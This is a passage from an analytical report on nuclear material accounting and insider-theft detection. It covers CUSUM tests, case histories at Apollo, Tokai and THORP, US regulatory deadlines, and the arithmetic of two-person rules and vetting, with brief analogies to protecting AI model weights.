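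The number of false alarms a plant should accept is partly a matter of judgement. Kuperman and colleagues note that false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who get too many may ignore them or switch off the equipment. Y-12's guards had a similar problem with their intrusion alarms. Lyman argued that people had become used to false alarms at airports after the attacks of September 2001, and that plutonium plants should accept more of them too.

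Accepting more false alarms would not help much at the plant in the example. If it tolerated a false alarm in one of five annual balances, the smallest loss it could detect 95 percent of the time would fall from 263 kg to 199 kg. That is still about 25 significant quantities, so the main problem is measurement error.

### Cumulative-sum tests

An accountant who tests each month separately ignores useful information. Five moderately high results in a row are more suspicious than one, even if none is high enough to trigger an alarm.

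The simplest remedy is to keep a running total of MUF and compare it with a limit. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *CuMUF*, this works well against a slow theft that starts early but less well against one that starts later. By the time a later theft starts, the total already contains the random errors of all the earlier months, so a few months of theft may not stand out.

Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, deals with this by discarding old results that give no sign of a loss. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page’s trend test* sets out the calculation. The accountant first expresses each month's MUF as a number of sigmas. Because successive balances share an inventory, an error in measuring it pushes one balance up and the next one down, so statisticians usually convert the series into independent values first. The accountant then adds each month's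 value to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. If the total is below zero, it goes back to zero. If it rises above a limit, h, there is an alarm. As a formula:

New total = the larger of (old total + this month's value − k) and 0

The table shows an invented example with k set at 0.5 and h at 4, in which someone starts stealing in the fourth month.

| Month | MUF (in sigmas) | Running total |
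|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.1 (alarm) |

None of these months would have set off an alarm if each had been tested separately against a limit of 1.645 sigma. If the errors are random and independent, false alarms at these settings would be about 340 months apart on average, by a standard approximation. A steady loss of one sigma a month would take about eight months to detect on average. In the earlier example one sigma is 6.7 kg, so about 55 kg would be missing by then.

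These settings are poor at catching an abrupt theft. A loss of 22 kg in one month adds only about 2.8 to the running total on average, which is not enough for an alarm if the total was near zero. A separate monthly test with a limit of 1.645 sigma would catch this theft 95 percent of the time. Raising k makes Page's test better at detecting abrupt losses but worse at detecting slow ones. Sandia National Laboratories suggests setting k at half the loss that the plant wants to detect, and notes that a plant might run two versions of the test side by side. Running both causes more false alarms unless the plant raises the limits.

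*Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) describes Page's test as optimal for detecting a change in a "minimax scenario", meaning that it has the shortest worst-case delay among tests with equally rare false alarms. This result assumes that the statistician knows how the data will look after the change. A plant does not know how much an insider will take each month, so it has to guess k. A company watching for weights leaving its network a little at a time would have to make a similar guess.

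### Near-real-time accounting

A full physical inventory of a large reprocessing plant takes about a week. Staff have to stop production, clean out the equipment, measure what they find and resolve any anomalies, so a weekly inventory would leave no time to run the plant.

Near-real-time accounting avoids the shutdown by estimating the stock while the plant is running. Most of the plutonium in process is in storage tanks between the main stages, where instruments can measure its volume and concentration. At THORP, a large British reprocessing plant, the stock in process could approach 600 kg, with more than 80 percent of it in such tanks, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Staff use computer models to estimate the stock in other equipment whose contents they cannot measure directly. They then close a balance daily or weekly and apply Page's test or a similar test to the results.

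Shorter periods help mainly against abrupt theft. In the example, about 154 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in one week, and with a 1 percent error in measuring that flow, a loss as small as 5 kg is detectable. But errors in measuring the stock do not shrink when the period gets shorter. If the plant holds 600 kg and measures it with a random error of 1 percent at the start and end of each week, the smallest detectable loss rises to about 28 kg. Measuring the tanks more accurately then helps more than shortening the period further.

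Other estimates fall in between. Gupta and Bicking, cited by Lovett, calculated that near-real-time accounting could reveal a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg over a year, assuming the usual error of 1 percent. Another estimate put the detection threshold at 15 to 30 kg. These are large improvements on about 250 kg, but all exceed one significant quantity.

The figure for a whole year needs more caution because no statistical test could reduce 263 kg to 24 kg if the entire 1 percent error were systematic. The plant must first estimate its systematic errors by recording MUF over a long period when staff are confident that nobody is removing material. The average becomes the plant's baseline, and later results that differ from it are suspicious.

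The baseline is also a weak point. If an insider were already stealing while staff collected the baseline data, the staff would count the theft as normal losses, much as Luch did with Smirnov's. An operator who planned to divert material later could add and remove material at random during this period, so that large variations would later look normal. The IAEA planned to compare each plant's figures with those from similar plants abroad, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that very few similar plants existed and that most had unique designs.

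A thief may also falsify the measurements. A 1982 IAEA report, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, pointed out that inspectors can handle abrupt and protracted theft differently. Someone who takes a lot at once must falsify the figures by a large amount, so a quick and fairly rough check should be enough. Someone who takes a little at a time needs only small falsifications. Inspectors need accurate measurements to look for these, but they have more time to make them.

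### Marvin Miller's criticism

In August 1990 the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, published *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper applied the basic calculation to the IAEA's goals. The standard agreement between the IAEA and a country sets the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Miller argued that the IAEA could not achieve this at large plutonium plants.

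Miller's example, as Lyman recounts it, was a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the size of the one Japan was planning at Rokkasho. One significant quantity was about 0.1 percent of the plutonium passing through it each year, while measurement errors at such plants were typically about 1 percent. Miller calculated that an annual balance could reliably reveal only losses of at least 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. He thought the IAEA's goals were a reasonable test of whether safeguards worked, partly because strict goals would also push countries to build accounting systems that could deter theft by insiders.

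The IAEA had already accepted that it could not meet the goal with accounting alone, and had adopted a weaker one, the accountancy verification goal, of 8 kg or 3.3 percent of a plant's annual plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. For a large plant this meant about 250 kg. The standard therefore reflected what the instruments could do, not how much plutonium a bomb needs. According to Lovett, the agency decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten the figure as instruments improved, because this would penalise operators for measuring well. It dropped the weaker goal from its criteria in 1991. Lyman thought this could be a way of hiding how poor the accounting was.

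Miller named three improvements that could change his conclusion: smaller measurement errors in the chemical process area, weekly near-real-time accounting, and better measurement of plutonium in waste. Lyman reviewed them 15 years later and found little progress. The IAEA still expected an error of 1 percent when a reprocessing plant closed its balance, and new instruments for waste still worked best on pure material. Lyman also doubted that near-real-time accounting had delivered what its supporters promised.

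Lovett's article, which came out a month before Miller's paper, was more optimistic about the technology. He thought an error of 0.3 percent was realistic, which would reduce the detectable loss in an annual balance to about 75 kg. Adding near-real-time accounting should then make the 8 kg goal achievable. He admitted that scaling the existing estimates down in proportion to the error was not strictly correct, and it would fail if most of the remaining error were systematic. But he also wrote that current safeguards for reprocessing were not effective and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political. He and Miller therefore disagreed less about the existing plants than about how much better future ones could be.

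### Seals, cameras and the route out

The other reply to Miller is that inspectors use more than the balance. Nuclear Engineering International describes accounting as the IAEA's basic measure, with containment and surveillance as important complements. Containment includes walls, sealed containers and seals, while surveillance mostly means cameras. Process monitoring adds continuous data on what moves between tanks, so inspectors can check whether the plant is running as its operator declared.

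These measures concern how somebody could get plutonium out, rather than how much is missing from the balance. The Office of Technology Assessment cites Lovett's estimate, from a 1987 IAEA report, that a thief would have to remove about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive solution to obtain 8 kg of plutonium near the start of the process, where workers dissolve the spent fuel in acid. The thief would need pipes and a shielded place to send the solution, and would have to replace it with similar liquid to hide the loss. Cameras or tank instruments might well reveal this even if 8 kg made no visible difference to the annual balance.

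The argument is weaker near the end of the process, where the same 8 kg is in only 30 to 40 litres of concentrated solution. A worker who removed one litre a week would have all of it in seven to nine months. This theft would hardly affect the accounts at the plant in the example, so the plant would depend on seals, cameras, tank instruments and exit detectors to detect it.

Kuperman and colleagues think seals and cameras are useful but cannot replace better accounting. Some plants seal tanks of plutonium solution and film the pools where they keep spent fuel, but much of a reprocessing plant is a maze of pipes, valves and pumps that inspectors cannot seal or watch. The shielding around the radioactive part of a large plant has more than 1,000 openings for pipes and other lines. Inspectors check the design during construction to identify the lines that could carry plutonium, but IAEA experts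 concede that they can never completely rule out hidden ones.

*Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2011) lists four sources of data at a reprocessing plant: material measurements, process monitoring, administrative procedures and physical protection. Using them together would make an insider's task harder, since an employee who knew how to stay within the measurement error might still have to explain an opened valve or a visit to the wrong room. The chance that a material balance will reveal a theft can be calculated, but nobody can put a reliable number on the chance that a camera or a seal will catch a particular employee. John Googin, a senior consultant at the Oak Ridge laboratory, told the Office of Technology Assessment that enough plutonium for a weapon could be lost inside a large plant for months, and that "some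 in operations will know how to take advantage of this for diversion".

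## What accounting found at nuclear plants

A statistical test of MUF assumes that a plant records what it moves and measures what it holds. In the 1960s a uranium plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, did neither reliably, and about 94 kg of its uranium-235 remains unexplained. Two later discrepancies, at Tokai in Japan and at THORP in Britain, had innocent causes, but at each plant a large amount of plutonium built up in the wrong place before staff dealt with it. American regulators responded to Apollo by requiring inventories and, two decades later, by setting deadlines for explaining alarms.

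### The shortfall at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel at Apollo, mostly from uranium that belonged to the US government, and recovered uranium from scrap. In 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the American nuclear industry, decided to leave accounting largely to the companies it licensed. It reasoned that "prudent businessmen" would look after uranium they had to pay for if they lost it, and that severe criminal penalties would deter theft. The General Accounting Office (1967), as GAO was then called, traced the problems at Apollo to this policy.

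AEC inspectors kept finding the same faults. In September 1960 they judged NUMEC's control of its uranium inadequate, but eight months later they were satisfied. In 1962 another team found that the company could not tell which part of the plant was losing uranium and had taken no inventory for 14 months. After a one-day visit in February 1963, the AEC's Oak Ridge office called NUMEC's performance "very commendable". In April 1964 the same office found its controls inadequate again. The AEC mostly made suggestions and never clearly told NUMEC what standard it had to meet.

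In September 1964 Oak Ridge compared the books with the stock for NUMEC's large contract to make nuclear rocket engine material for the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory. The books showed 274 kg of uranium, but inspectors found only 186 kg. Some of the 88 kg difference might have been due to taking the inventory while the plant was running, and Oak Ridge gave NUMEC time to sort out its records. NUMEC then asked for more time because it had a new accounting representative, and in December Oak Ridge and NUMEC cancelled the rest of the survey.

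The next inventory, in April 1965, showed a shortfall of 53 kg of uranium-235, worth about $735,000, on the same contract. NUMEC rejected the figure because it left out uranium caught in about 700 air filters. In November AEC headquarters sent its own team to work out how much the plant had lost since it opened. The team put the loss at 178 kg of uranium-235, 29 kg more than NUMEC had reported. Known routes such as drains, chimneys and buried waste could account for 84.2 kg of this, but the team could not explain the other 93.8 kg.

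The unexplained part was nearly four significant quantities, but it was only about 0.6 percent of the uranium-235 that the plant had received. A small systematic error in measuring what went in and out could therefore have produced it.

Sources give several other totals. NUMEC's records put the cumulative loss at about 260 kg by the end of 1966. Mattson writes in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, that the loss later reached 269 kg and that regulators expected 337 kg to remain unaccounted for once a later owner had dismantled the plant. The 178 and 260 kg figures include losses with a known cause, so neither is an estimate of how much someone might have stolen.

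### Why the books could not decide

NUMEC had divided the plant into areas, and staff were supposed to record what entered and left each one. With complete records, an investigator could have found the area and the month in which the uranium disappeared. But foremen kept the transfer slips themselves, and some slips went missing before anyone entered them in the ledger. Staff took inventories for the whole plant rather than for each area. Supervisors had also thrown out many production records in a clean-up during a strike in early 1964.

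The company had also mixed uranium from different customers. When the rocket contract ended, NUMEC still owed the government 322 kg of uranium containing 300 kg of fissile uranium-235. By November 1966 it had returned 391 kg of uranium, more than it owed, but this contained only 233 kg of uranium-235, which was 67 kg too little. Some of what it returned must have come from other jobs that used less enriched uranium.

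This mixing made it impossible to tell when the loss had occurred. According to the General Accounting Office, NUMEC might have lost the uranium on the rocket contract itself, or it might have lost it on many jobs over several years, covering each shortage with uranium from the next job until the rocket contract ended and no uranium was left to cover the shortage. The auditors thought the evidence pointed to losses over several years, but they could not reach a firm conclusion from the records.

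NUMEC paid about $929,000 for the missing 67 kg. The payment protected the government's finances, as the 1955 policy intended, but did not establish where the uranium was. In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that the accounting system might not reveal a deliberate and systematic diversion, because it rested on the presumption that companies were honest.

### Theft for Israel or losses in the plant

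Suspicion fell on NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. He was a committed supporter of Israel, and NUMEC had formed a joint company with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Some CIA officials concluded that uranium from Apollo had gone into Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Mattson considers the evidence for this strong but not beyond dispute.

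The best evidence may be uranium that the CIA reportedly found near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. It apparently came from the American enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. If it was enriched to 97.7 percent, as Mattson believes, it matched fuel that NUMEC had processed and that was made only for US Navy reactors. The HEU that the United States had legally supplied to Israel for a research reactor was enriched to only 93 percent.

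However, the CIA has not released the laboratory results. The only document in Mattson's collection that is evidence for the Portsmouth uranium is a note by Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, of what two government inspectors told him in 1978. The rocket contract, to which the AEC attributed 61 kg of the loss, used uranium enriched to about 93 percent, so any 97.7 percent uranium at Dimona would have come from a different job. Apollo could still be the source, since NUMEC mixed its customers' material, but the Dimona samples cannot directly explain the rocket shortfall.

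In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers on the loading dock one night in early 1965, putting what looked like canisters of HEU onto a truck. He said the shipping papers named an Israeli shipping line and that a manager later threatened him to keep him quiet. His account fits the date of the shortfall, but he gave it 15 years later, after the plant's new owner had dismissed him. Four Israelis linked to the intelligence services visited NUMEC in September 1968. By then the uranium had been missing for at least three years, and the visit shows only that Shapiro had such contacts.

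Most of the evidence for ordinary losses comes from the plant itself. NUMEC was doing work that nobody had done commercially before, and it described one process as "extremely dirty and dusty". It had buried waste that it believed contained almost no uranium, but workers who dug up two of the pits in 1965 recovered about 7 kg of uranium-235. Staff had not recorded all the uranium that went up the chimneys and down the drains.

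The losses also continued after the AEC began watching more closely. They grew by about 82 kg in the 14 months after the 1965 survey, and remained at about 1.2 percent of everything the plant had received. NUMEC attributed nearly all the increase to the large quantities it was processing. A wasteful process explains such a steady rate more easily than one large theft in early 1965 does, although an insider could have taken uranium throughout.

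Early official statements that there was no evidence of theft deserve little weight because the authorities had barely looked for any. In February 1966 Seaborg told Congress that an FBI inquiry was not warranted. FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should register as a foreign agent, but did not ask him about the uranium. The FBI investigated him in 1968 and 1969 at the CIA's request, and opened a criminal investigation in 1976. Shapiro denied any part in a diversion, and prosecutors never charged him. A National Security Council official wrote in 1977 that the CIA's case was "persuasive, though not conclusive".

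GAO reviewed the affair again in 1978, in a secret report that the government released in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) found that the report only highlighted the mystery. Opinions still differ on what happened to the uranium. Gilinsky's *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* treats theft by Israel as a fact and criticises the United States for failing to react. Thomas's *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (2017) suggests that the only way to find the uranium may be to dig up the company's old waste dump. The arguments for theft rely on intelligence reports and witnesses, because the material accounts are compatible with either explanation.

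### Plutonium dust at Tokai

A plant at Tokai, Japan, made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Workers handled the powder in glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with built-in gloves. Some powder settled inside the boxes as hold-up, and by 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, was missing from the plant's accounts.

Japanese officials confirmed on 10 May 1994 that the plutonium had accumulated as dust in 17 glove boxes. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that they did so reluctantly, under heavy criticism from an American group. According to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*, the Nuclear Control Institute, which had published Miller's criticism of safeguards four years earlier, asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. A spokesman for the operator said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain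 stuck in the production line." His surprise suggests why the operator let the dust accumulate, since a plant that expects some plutonium to stick in its equipment can keep attributing a growing discrepancy to that.

The IAEA did not treat the discrepancy as a sign of theft. According to a North Korean statement that the IAEA (1994) circulated, the agency maintained that it had already known about the dust. North Korea disputed this and accused the agency of favouring Japan. North Korea was not a neutral critic, because the IAEA then suspected it of diverting plutonium for weapons.

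Staff can know that the boxes contain dust without knowing how much. If they estimated the hold-up at 70 kg with an error of 10 percent, the uncertainty would be 7 kg, almost a significant quantity. An insider could take several kilograms, and the plant could sincerely attribute the loss to dust until somebody cleaned out the equipment and measured what was there. Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, thought a diversion unlikely but argued that other countries might suspect one if the IAEA could not identify exactly where the plutonium was.

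A separate plant at Tokai, which reprocessed spent fuel, had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reports that the government denied any illicit removal. An official quoted by Dawn attributed the shortfall mostly to poor measurement and miscalculation. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was about 3 percent of the expected total. It averaged about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year over the plant's 25 years of operation. The official explanation is plausible because the expected total was an estimate of what the spent fuel contained, but an insider taking several kilograms a year could have produced a similar shortfall.

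### The leak at THORP

At THORP, the British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, workers cut up spent fuel, dissolved it in nitric acid and sent the solution to a tank where they measured it for the accounts. The tank hung from supports and moved when the solution was stirred, which strained the attached pipes more than the designers had expected. One pipe began to leak before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, and broke completely in January 2005. The solution ran onto the floor of a shielded room too radioactive for anyone to enter.

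World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* says the accounts revealed the problem in April, when calculations showed a discrepancy between what went into the process and what came out. On 20 April a camera inspection found 83,000 litres of solution on the floor. It contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a set of engineering case studies.

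The plutonium amounted to 20 significant quantities, but even a loss of this size might not have set off an alarm in an annual balance. At the large plant in the earlier example, the chance of an alarm would be about 64 percent. More frequent balances would help, but only if staff acted on the results.

THORP's staff missed other signs of trouble. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* notes that the plant's safety case, the formal argument that it was safe to run, assumed staff would detect such a leak within days, but they took at least eight months. The company's inquiry, quoted by The Independent (2005), found that staff had missed opportunities between January and 19 April. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) also blamed operators for failing to monitor process indicators.

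The delay seems to have happened mainly because people thought a leak was unlikely. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the inquiry described a "new plant" culture in which nobody expected THORP to leak. Staff who believed this would first look for a mistake in the figures. A court fined the operator £500,000. The safety regulator's investigation led to 55 recommendations and actions, according to Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report*.

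The discrepancy would have looked much the same if somebody had pumped the solution out of the building. Accountants could estimate how much was missing, but finding the solution took a camera. Similarly, workers at Apollo had to dig up waste, and officials at Tokai had to trace plutonium to the glove boxes. An alarm in the accounts is therefore a reason to search a plant, and whether that search happens in time depends on who has to do it and by when.

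### American rules after Apollo

The AEC stopped relying on prudent businessmen in May 1966. In January 1967 it approved rules that required companies holding more than a minimum amount of nuclear material to submit written accounting procedures and take an inventory at least once a year. It also told its inspectors to investigate the causes of losses, which their earlier instructions for companies like NUMEC had not required. NUMEC was still slow to improve. The AEC postponed an inventory check planned for April 1967 because about half the company's uranium was in scrap, which is hard to measure.

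The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In 1982 it began moving the accounting rules into a separate part, 10 CFR Part 74, according to its *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002). The strictest section, for plants with enough plutonium or HEU to make a bomb, dates from 1987. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985) contains the current text.

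The strict rules apply to plants that may hold at least five "formula kilograms", equal to 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU or 2 kg of plutonium. These amounts are a fifth and a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantities. These plants must be able to detect a loss of five formula kilograms.

| What staff check | What the check must achieve | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Material being processed | 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of five formula kilograms from one process step | 3 working days if the material is easy to carry and directly usable in a bomb, otherwise 7 days |
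| Sealed items in a vault | 99% chance of detecting missing items that total five formula kilograms | 30 or 60 days, by the same distinction |
| Most sealed items elsewhere in the protected area | The same 99% chance | 3 working days or 7 days, by the same distinction |
| The whole plant | Investigation of any difference above three standard errors and above 200 g of plutonium or 300 g of uranium-235 | An inventory every six months, with results within 45 days |

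For the whole plant, the standard error of the inventory difference (the American term for sigma-MUF) must be below 0.1 percent of the "active inventory", which is roughly the sum of the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock. If each of these is 1,500 kg of uranium-235, the active inventory is 6,000 kg and the standard error must be below 6 kg. Staff would investigate a difference of more than 18 kg. If the standard error were at the limit, a thief who took 5 kg would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of triggering an investigation, so the six-monthly inventory could not protect the plant by itself.

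Process monitoring is meant to close this gap by testing each step separately every few days, so that each test covers less material. To detect a 5 kg loss with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false alarm rate, sigma for a step must be no more than about 1.5 kg, according to the formula for the smallest detectable loss. Staff must also investigate any difference at one step that exceeds both 25 g and three standard deviations, and look for trends in successive results to catch someone like Smirnov, who took a little at a time.

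For sealed items, staff may check a random sample. Suppose a vault holds 500 cans, each containing 1 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, and a thief has taken five. The chance that a random sample of *m* cans includes none of the five is approximately (1 − *m*/500)⁵. Staff must check about 300 cans to cut this chance to 1 percent. If each can held only 100 g, the thief would have to take 50 to get the same amount, and staff would need to check only about 42. Staff must therefore check many more items when a few hold enough material for a bomb. They must also check that nobody has opened the cans.

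The rules require a plant's accounting system to be able to detect false records made by one employee "in any position", or by an accountant working with one other person who has certain security and accounting duties. Accounting staff must be independent of production, and one person's work must serve as a check on another's. A rule like this would have made Smirnov's theft at Luch harder.

### Who has to explain an alarm, and by when

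Under Part 74, an alarm can be a missing item, a broken seal, a flow of material where there should be none, or a difference above the set threshold. The operator must find the cause within a period the regulator approved for that plant. It may close the case only if it finds a clerical error that clearly explains the alarm, identifies another cause, or shows that no material is missing. If it misses the deadline, it must telephone the regulator within 24 hours, or on the next working day after a weekend or holiday.

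After an apparent abrupt loss of more than five formula kilograms, the operator must tell the regulator within 24 hours that it has begun an investigation. It must also suspend the related processing until the investigation is finished, unless stopping would make the cause harder to find. A continuous process may run for another 24 hours while staff check the records and calculations. These rules discourage staff from assuming that the figures are wrong and carrying on working, as staff at THORP seem to have done.

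At Apollo, seven months passed between the inventory that showed 88 kg of uranium missing and the next one. Current rules would require a plant to investigate and report such a difference within 45 days of starting the inventory. Under that deadline, investigators at Apollo would have started while the transfer slips were more recent and employees could still remember what they had done. They might not have been able to explain the difference, however, if records had already been thrown away.

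An operator that discovers a theft, an attempted theft or a loss must notify the regulator within one hour, the shortest of the reporting deadlines. This deadline does not apply to an inventory difference, which is reasonable because most differences are measurement errors. However, an insider whose theft looks like an ordinary difference gains time, so the slower deadlines matter more for catching such an insider.

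The strict section does not cover plants that reprocess spent fuel, so an American equivalent of THORP would be exempt from these deadlines. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a simpler way to license such plants, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). The proposal, *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, does not list Part 74 among the parts it would amend, so the exemption would apparently remain.

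The IAEA's timeliness goals are meant for catching governments rather than employees. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within:

- one month for plutonium or HEU that has not been in a reactor
- three months for plutonium or HEU in spent fuel
- one year for natural or low-enriched uranium

The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared thief would need 7 to 10 days to make bomb components from plutonium or HEU metal, which is shorter than the one-month goal. The American limit of three working days for the most easily used material is shorter still, but it applies to the plant's own staff, who are there every day. The IAEA's goals concern detection and set no deadline for operators to clean out their equipment. If the agency did know about the dust at Tokai all along, its inspectors noticed the plutonium long before anyone could show exactly how much was in the glove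 boxes.

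## Two-person rules and staff vetting in practice

American accounting rules require one employee's work to serve as a check on another's. A two-person rule is stricter, because two authorised people must take part in a sensitive act or approve it. Smirnov stole uranium at Luch when his colleagues went out to smoke. If the institute had made him stop work whenever he was alone, he would have needed an accomplice or a very inattentive colleague. The protection such a rule gives depends largely on what the second person can see.

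### Presence, keys and approval at a distance

The American armed forces apply a demanding form of the two-person rule to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A guard who knows nothing about warheads does not count as the second person. This form of the rule therefore occupies a second qualified person full time.

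In most settings, requiring two keys gives weaker protection than requiring two people to stay present. A vault may have two locks, with a different employee holding the key to each. Both employees must agree to open the door, but a theft begins after it opens, and if one of them goes to lunch, the other is alone with the contents. Two keys work better in a missile launch centre, where the switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both, because turning the keys is itself the dangerous act.

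In the cheapest form of the two-person rule, the second person reads and approves a request remotely. This leaves a record of both people's names, but the approver judges only a description of the act. An engineer given access to copy test data could copy something else. Software can reduce this risk by running only the exact command that the approver saw. For computer work, that may be safer than having a colleague watch in person, because the colleague would struggle to follow a long script as it ran. The two-party approval that some AI companies require for access to weights is also remote.

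### What a second person is worth

Suppose that 1 in 100 employees would steal if they could. This figure is invented for easy arithmetic and is probably too high for most workplaces. Without a two-person rule, the chance that a randomly chosen employee would steal successfully is 1 in 100. With the rule, a thief needs a second thief as a partner, assuming honest colleagues always refuse to help. If employees make their choices independently, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair would steal is 1 in 10,000.

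Honest colleagues do not always refuse, however, because they are busy and a bad request can look like a routine one. Suppose they let through 20 percent of bad requests. The chance that the person asking is a thief and gets approval is then:

0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 0.00208, or about 1 in 480

This is only about five times better than having no rule. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from honest approvers who are not paying attention, so making approvers more careful reduces it much more than making them more honest.

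| Bad requests that honest approvers let through | Chance of a successful theft | Improvement over no rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 2% | 1 in 3,400 | 34 times |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 5 times |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 2 times |

An error rate of 20 percent is not especially pessimistic. At the Russian plant where officials tested the sentries by sending people out with material, the sentries missed between a third and a half of those people. A company can measure its own rate by sending its approvers fake requests that they should refuse.

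The calculation also applies only to a thief who asks once. If a refusal has no consequences, he can try again with somebody else, and after five attempts he has a 67 percent chance of at least one approval. Approvers should therefore report suspicious requests as well as refuse them.

An average of 20 percent may also hide large differences between approvers. Perhaps four out of five check every request properly and the fifth approves everything. Colleagues usually know who that is, and a thief who can choose his approver will succeed almost every time. Assigning approvers at random removes this choice.

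### Accomplices and superiors

The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to a pair chosen at random, but thieves may look for each other. If 100 people have access and each has a 1 percent chance of being a thief, the chance that the group includes at least two thieves is 26 percent. With 20 people, it is below 2 percent. A two-person rule is therefore considerably stronger when fewer people have access.

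An insider who wants an accomplice still has to find a willing colleague, and asking the wrong one could lead to arrest. Money may make recruiting easier because it can be shared. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a paper on insiders in nuclear command, control and communications, cites a 1990 study of 62 insider crimes in other industries. Money was the motive for 92 percent of insiders who conspired with other insiders, compared with 68 percent of those who acted alone. The rest of the lone insiders acted mainly out of emotional disturbance, including anger at their employer, which is harder to use to recruit a colleague.

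A manager may not need an accomplice, because people find it hard to challenge a superior. In a survey at a large energy organisation, also cited by Schouten, staff were less likely to intervene over a colleague's worrying behaviour if that colleague was senior. If subordinates let through 60 percent of their manager's bad requests, the chance of a successful theft rises to about 1 in 170.

The manager could also order one honest engineer to copy some files and another to approve the copying, giving both a plausible reason. The two-person rule would then fail even though neither engineer was corrupt. An approver who works for a different manager and can ask where the files are going would be a better safeguard.

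### Personnel reliability programmes

Vetting is meant to reduce the share of employees who would steal. In nuclear weapons work, the armed forces combine it with continuing supervision in a personnel reliability programme. Before certifying someone, officials check the person's identity, criminal record, finances, foreign contacts, and medical and psychological history. Afterwards, supervisors and doctors watch for changes, and colleagues are supposed to report anything that worries them. Commanders can suspend a person from sensitive duties for a few weeks, for instance during treatment with strong painkillers, or remove the person permanently.

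Continuing supervision is necessary because most insiders seem to develop their motives after joining, as Schouten notes. He cites a Defense Department study of Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. In a third of cases, a good or bad life event in the previous six to eight months had triggered the spying. A background check repeated every five years would usually come too late to catch such a change.

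The same study found that motives shifted over time. In the 1980s, 74 percent of the spies acted for money alone. Between 1990 and 2007, only 7 percent did, while 57 percent had divided loyalties and 22 percent were disgruntled. Officials who looked mainly for debts would have missed many of the later spies.

Certification can miss dangerous people. The submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, once housed 1,700 nuclear weapons and 5,000 service members, of whom just over a fifth were certified under the reliability programme. A 1991 paper described four cases there within one year in which certified people killed themselves or others: two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. None of these people stole anything, but the programme is supposed to detect instability as well as disloyalty.

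Organisations sometimes ignore warning signs because they are short of staff. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. His poor performance and extremist views were well known, but according to Schouten, the Army promoted him and sent him to Fort Hood because it had too few psychiatrists. Schouten worries that nuclear employers may lower their standards because they also have trouble recruiting.

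Successes are harder to identify. Schouten thinks a government insider-threat programme probably led to the arrest of Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant whom prosecutors accused of planning mass violence, before he could act. But if officials remove someone who has done nothing yet, they cannot find out whether he would have. So they don't know how many thefts vetting has prevented, or how many harmless people have lost their jobs because of it.

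Colleagues face the same uncertainty. In the energy company survey, the main obstacles to intervening were that staff doubted they had understood what they saw and didn't know how to respond. They were also more willing to act if they trusted that their report would stay confidential. Training and a confidential reporting channel are therefore likely to help more than another reminder that reporting is compulsory.

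Vetting files are themselves a risk. In 2015 hackers stole the records of about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, including background checks for security clearances. A foreign intelligence service could use such files to find employees with debts or secrets and put pressure on them.

### The National Security Agency after Snowden

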